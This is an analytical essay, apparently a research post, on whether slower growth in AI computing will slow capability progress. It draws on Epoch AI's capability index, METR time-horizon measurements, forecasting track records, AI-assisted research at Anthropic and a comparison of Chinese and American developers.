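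Chips were also scarce. Transformer cites Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the GPT pattern would have meant a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have needed at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months while also serving users and running experiments. It was under pressure to release something sooner, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

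A limit on chips therefore helped keep GPT-5's training run small, but it did not visibly reduce the model's capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-5 scored 150, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, came out a month before GPT-5 and used more compute, but scored 146.9.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated the benefit of extra pretraining from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and did at least as well as that estimate predicted, so its score does not mean that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. Reasoning training offered a larger gain for less money.

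The comparison is weaker evidence against a link between growth in computing and growth in capability than it first appears, because the final training run is only part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected that it would spend $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. These figures imply that OpenAI's research compute grew roughly 2.7-fold (1.8 × 1.49) in the year its flagship training run shrank.

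Even that growth doesn't explain the improvement in time horizons. With the multiplier of 0.9 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, 2.7-fold growth in research compute should have lengthened the time horizon 2.4-fold in a year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or 6.5-fold growth a year. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon grew about twice as fast as the formula implies. The spending figures are uncertain, but only a very large error in them would close that gap.

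Epoch AI expected the pause in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but public data do not yet show whether the prediction was right.

### The capability index since 2024

The index's top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. For scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130.

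Growth in the index more than doubled on a logarithmic scale, but growth in computing did not speed up. Training compute for the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, or by half on a logarithmic scale.

Reasoning may not fully explain the acceleration. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. Developers had also begun to focus more on reinforcement learning. The estimated dates are imprecise because they depend on a few record-setting models, so the data can't show how much reasoning and reinforcement learning each contributed.

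Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend implied about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the model was at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, which moved scores by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

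In the months before its release, the data showed how easily a slowdown can appear. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten it in the data Epoch AI collected on 1 September. By then the top score was about 2.5 points below the trend. A forecaster who already expected limits to slow progress could have mistaken this gap for confirmation.

We can use the scores to roughly compare extrapolation with a forecast adjusted for slower growth in computing. A line from the first reasoning model on the index to GPT-5 rises 14.8 points a year. Halving that slope gives the forecast of someone who expected growth in computing to halve and growth in capability to slow in proportion. The table also includes the older trend for models without reasoning.

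| Forecast for 9 November 2026 | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trend, extended from August 2025 | 169 | 174 | −5 points |
| Same trend at half the slope | 159 | 174 | −15 points |
| Non-reasoning trend, extended from February 2025 | 146 | 174 | −28 points |

All three forecasts are too low, and the worst is a pure extrapolation. In early 2025 a forecaster had to decide whether the first few reasoning models had started a new trend, and that choice affected the forecast more than halving the slope.

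### METR's time horizons

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more long tasks. The estimated doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

By May 2026, METR had few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person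 about a working week and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The table starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and counts a working week as 40 hours. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

| Assumed doubling time | Time horizon in November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 135 days (the pace in 2025) | 26 hours | −0.2 |
| 210 days (the original trend) | 11 hours | −0.6 |
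| 420 days (half the original growth rate) | 5 hours | −0.9 |

The measurements are uncertain enough to affect the size of these errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Astra's true time horizon were lower by that factor, at about 17 hours, the original trend would do about as well as the faster one. The halved rate would still do worst, with an error of −0.5. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every test. METR may also have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

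Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate growth in the years when models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-5 was already past that range, so this can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5.

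No published forecast of a slowdown caused by computing has been proved wrong on this measure yet, because the slowdown in the main forecast does not begin until about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues projected a one-month time horizon in 2029 if the trend continued and in 2033 if growth in computing slowed. But the starting point has since risen a long way, to a working week, which is only two doublings short of a month. AI agents would reach a one-month horizon in early 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in early 2029 if each takes 14.

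Progress looks slower on tasks that a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, so it may have helped much less with tasks that require judgment.

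Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument from companies' data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from the capability index were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. A large gap is unsurprising because the internal tasks are messier than METR's. More importantly, Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, ability at real work may depend on computing in a way that benchmarks don't measure, but four months of data from one company is too little to tell.

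### More work from each chip

Epoch AI's index of inference performance measures how well chips run AI models, which depends on more than their arithmetic speed. Using the index and chip sales, Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

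If growth in computing power slowed from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year (half the rate on a logarithmic scale) and this efficiency gain continued, capacity for agents would still grow about 2.9-fold a year. On the same scale, its growth rate would fall by 31% instead of 50%. But the gain depends on companies continuing to buy better chips, so a shortage that delayed those chips would slow both sources of growth at once.

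The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper computing accounts for less than a fifth of even the 9-fold decline on a logarithmic scale (log 1.49 ÷ log 9). Most of the rest presumably comes from better software and from smaller models that match older, larger ones.

More efficient inference also helps developers train models, since halving the computing needed to run a model lets them make twice as many attempts in reinforcement learning with the same chips. This is one reason to expect a chip shortage to slow capability growth less than proportionally.

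A computing shortage may affect prices and usage limits before it affects capability. Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive if demand overtakes capacity. A forecast based on a chip shortage could then correctly predict how much AI people use but still be wrong about what the best model can do.

### AI as a substitute for computing in research

AI can also do some of the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this had gone at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck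 that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Anthropic's spending on computing was also growing about fourfold a year, so its experience shows what happens when AI labour and computing grow together.

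Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 model of AI progress, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) that the finding counts against the strongest version of the case for limits, because extra research labour could not have doubled the pace of progress if experiments were a severe bottleneck. But computing could still become a bottleneck as labour grows further. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers could not discover them without more chips. Davidson therefore changed his view of pass-through only slightly.

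### Forecasters who expected less than the trend

Capability forecasts have often been too low, but a low forecast shows how well adjusting for limits works only if the forecaster lowered it because of a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is mostly a test of general caution. Its superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its subject experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute's later accuracy review found the same pattern on three standard AI tests, where superforecasters had assigned probabilities of between 7% and 20% to the scores that models reached.

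Those forecasters were estimating how hard the problems were for AI, not adjusting a trend line downward for a shortage. Their poor results are a reason to distrust intuition about capability, but they provide little evidence about whether a chip shortage should lower a forecast.

A later panel seems to have made a similar mistake. *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an article on gentic.news, reports that in early May 2026 superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3–4 hours by the end of the year, and that Claude Mythos reached that level the same month. These details need confirmation because the site's articles are AI-generated and this one relies on a social-media post. The article puts the best systems of 2025 at 30–60 minutes, which would grow to 1.6–3.3 hours after a year if the time horizon doubled every seven months. The panel therefore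 expected faster growth than the original trend, but its forecast was still too low.

Villalobos and colleagues provide a better test because they named a limit. They thought AI progress might slow once high-quality text ran out, around mid-2024. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, about when the slowdown might have begun. Villalobos and colleagues had said only that progress might slow, so this counts only mildly against them.

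| Forecast | Limit given as the reason | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel (2019) | Growth in training compute hard to sustain | No date or amount to score |
| Villalobos and colleagues (2022) | High-quality text, around mid-2024 | Index growth accelerated in 2024 |
| Superforecasters (2022) | None, mainly caution | Too low on all four AI questions |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | OpenAI's spending on compute, from about 2028 | Not yet due |
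| Superforecaster panel (2026) | None reported | Too low within weeks |

Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated how quickly extra computing would raise capability. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt found some arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, since developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. On those arguments, the 50% time horizon might have reached 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a forecast of 8 hours would have been 0.5 orders of magnitude too high.

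### Why a slowdown may still be ahead

Forecasters who expect slower progress can reply that reasoning was a one-off gain. Developers could expand post-training with little extra compute because it began at about 1% of the compute used in a run. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were expanding post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought the pace could not last much more than another year.

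After that year passed, Fable 5.2 scored above the trend. Developers may have started larger runs without disclosing them, found another easy source of improvement, or begun to benefit from AI's help with research. The next two years should be more informative. The index will reach about 186 in November 2028 if its growth returns to 6 points a year, or about 202 if it keeps rising by 14.

Capability may also lag behind computing. A data centre that opens behind schedule this year delays next year's experiments and the models that depend on them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when growth in computing changes, algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new pace within months. At that speed, the effect of slower growth in chip sales since 2024 would already be visible. The lag could be longer where developers need several generations of experiments to make a new method work.

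The most serious problem with the evidence is that growth in the leading developers' total computing has not clearly slowed. Growth in new chip capacity fell after 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic took a larger share of the world's computing, and their combined computing kept growing about fourfold a year. GPT-5 shows that a developer can improve its models with a smaller final training run, but we can't infer from it what would happen if growth in the developer's whole computing budget halved.

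Comparing Chinese and American developers can partly substitute for that missing test, because Chinese developers have had much less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. At fourfold growth a year, that sevenfold difference equals about 17 months of growth. Yet Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the capability index. The best American model had passed that level only four months earlier.

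Followers can copy published methods, train on the output of stronger models and skip experiments that others have already tried. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and national totals don't show how much computing any one developer had. The short gap is good evidence that a developer with fewer chips can stay close behind the leaders, but leaders who ran short of computing would have nobody ahead of them to copy.
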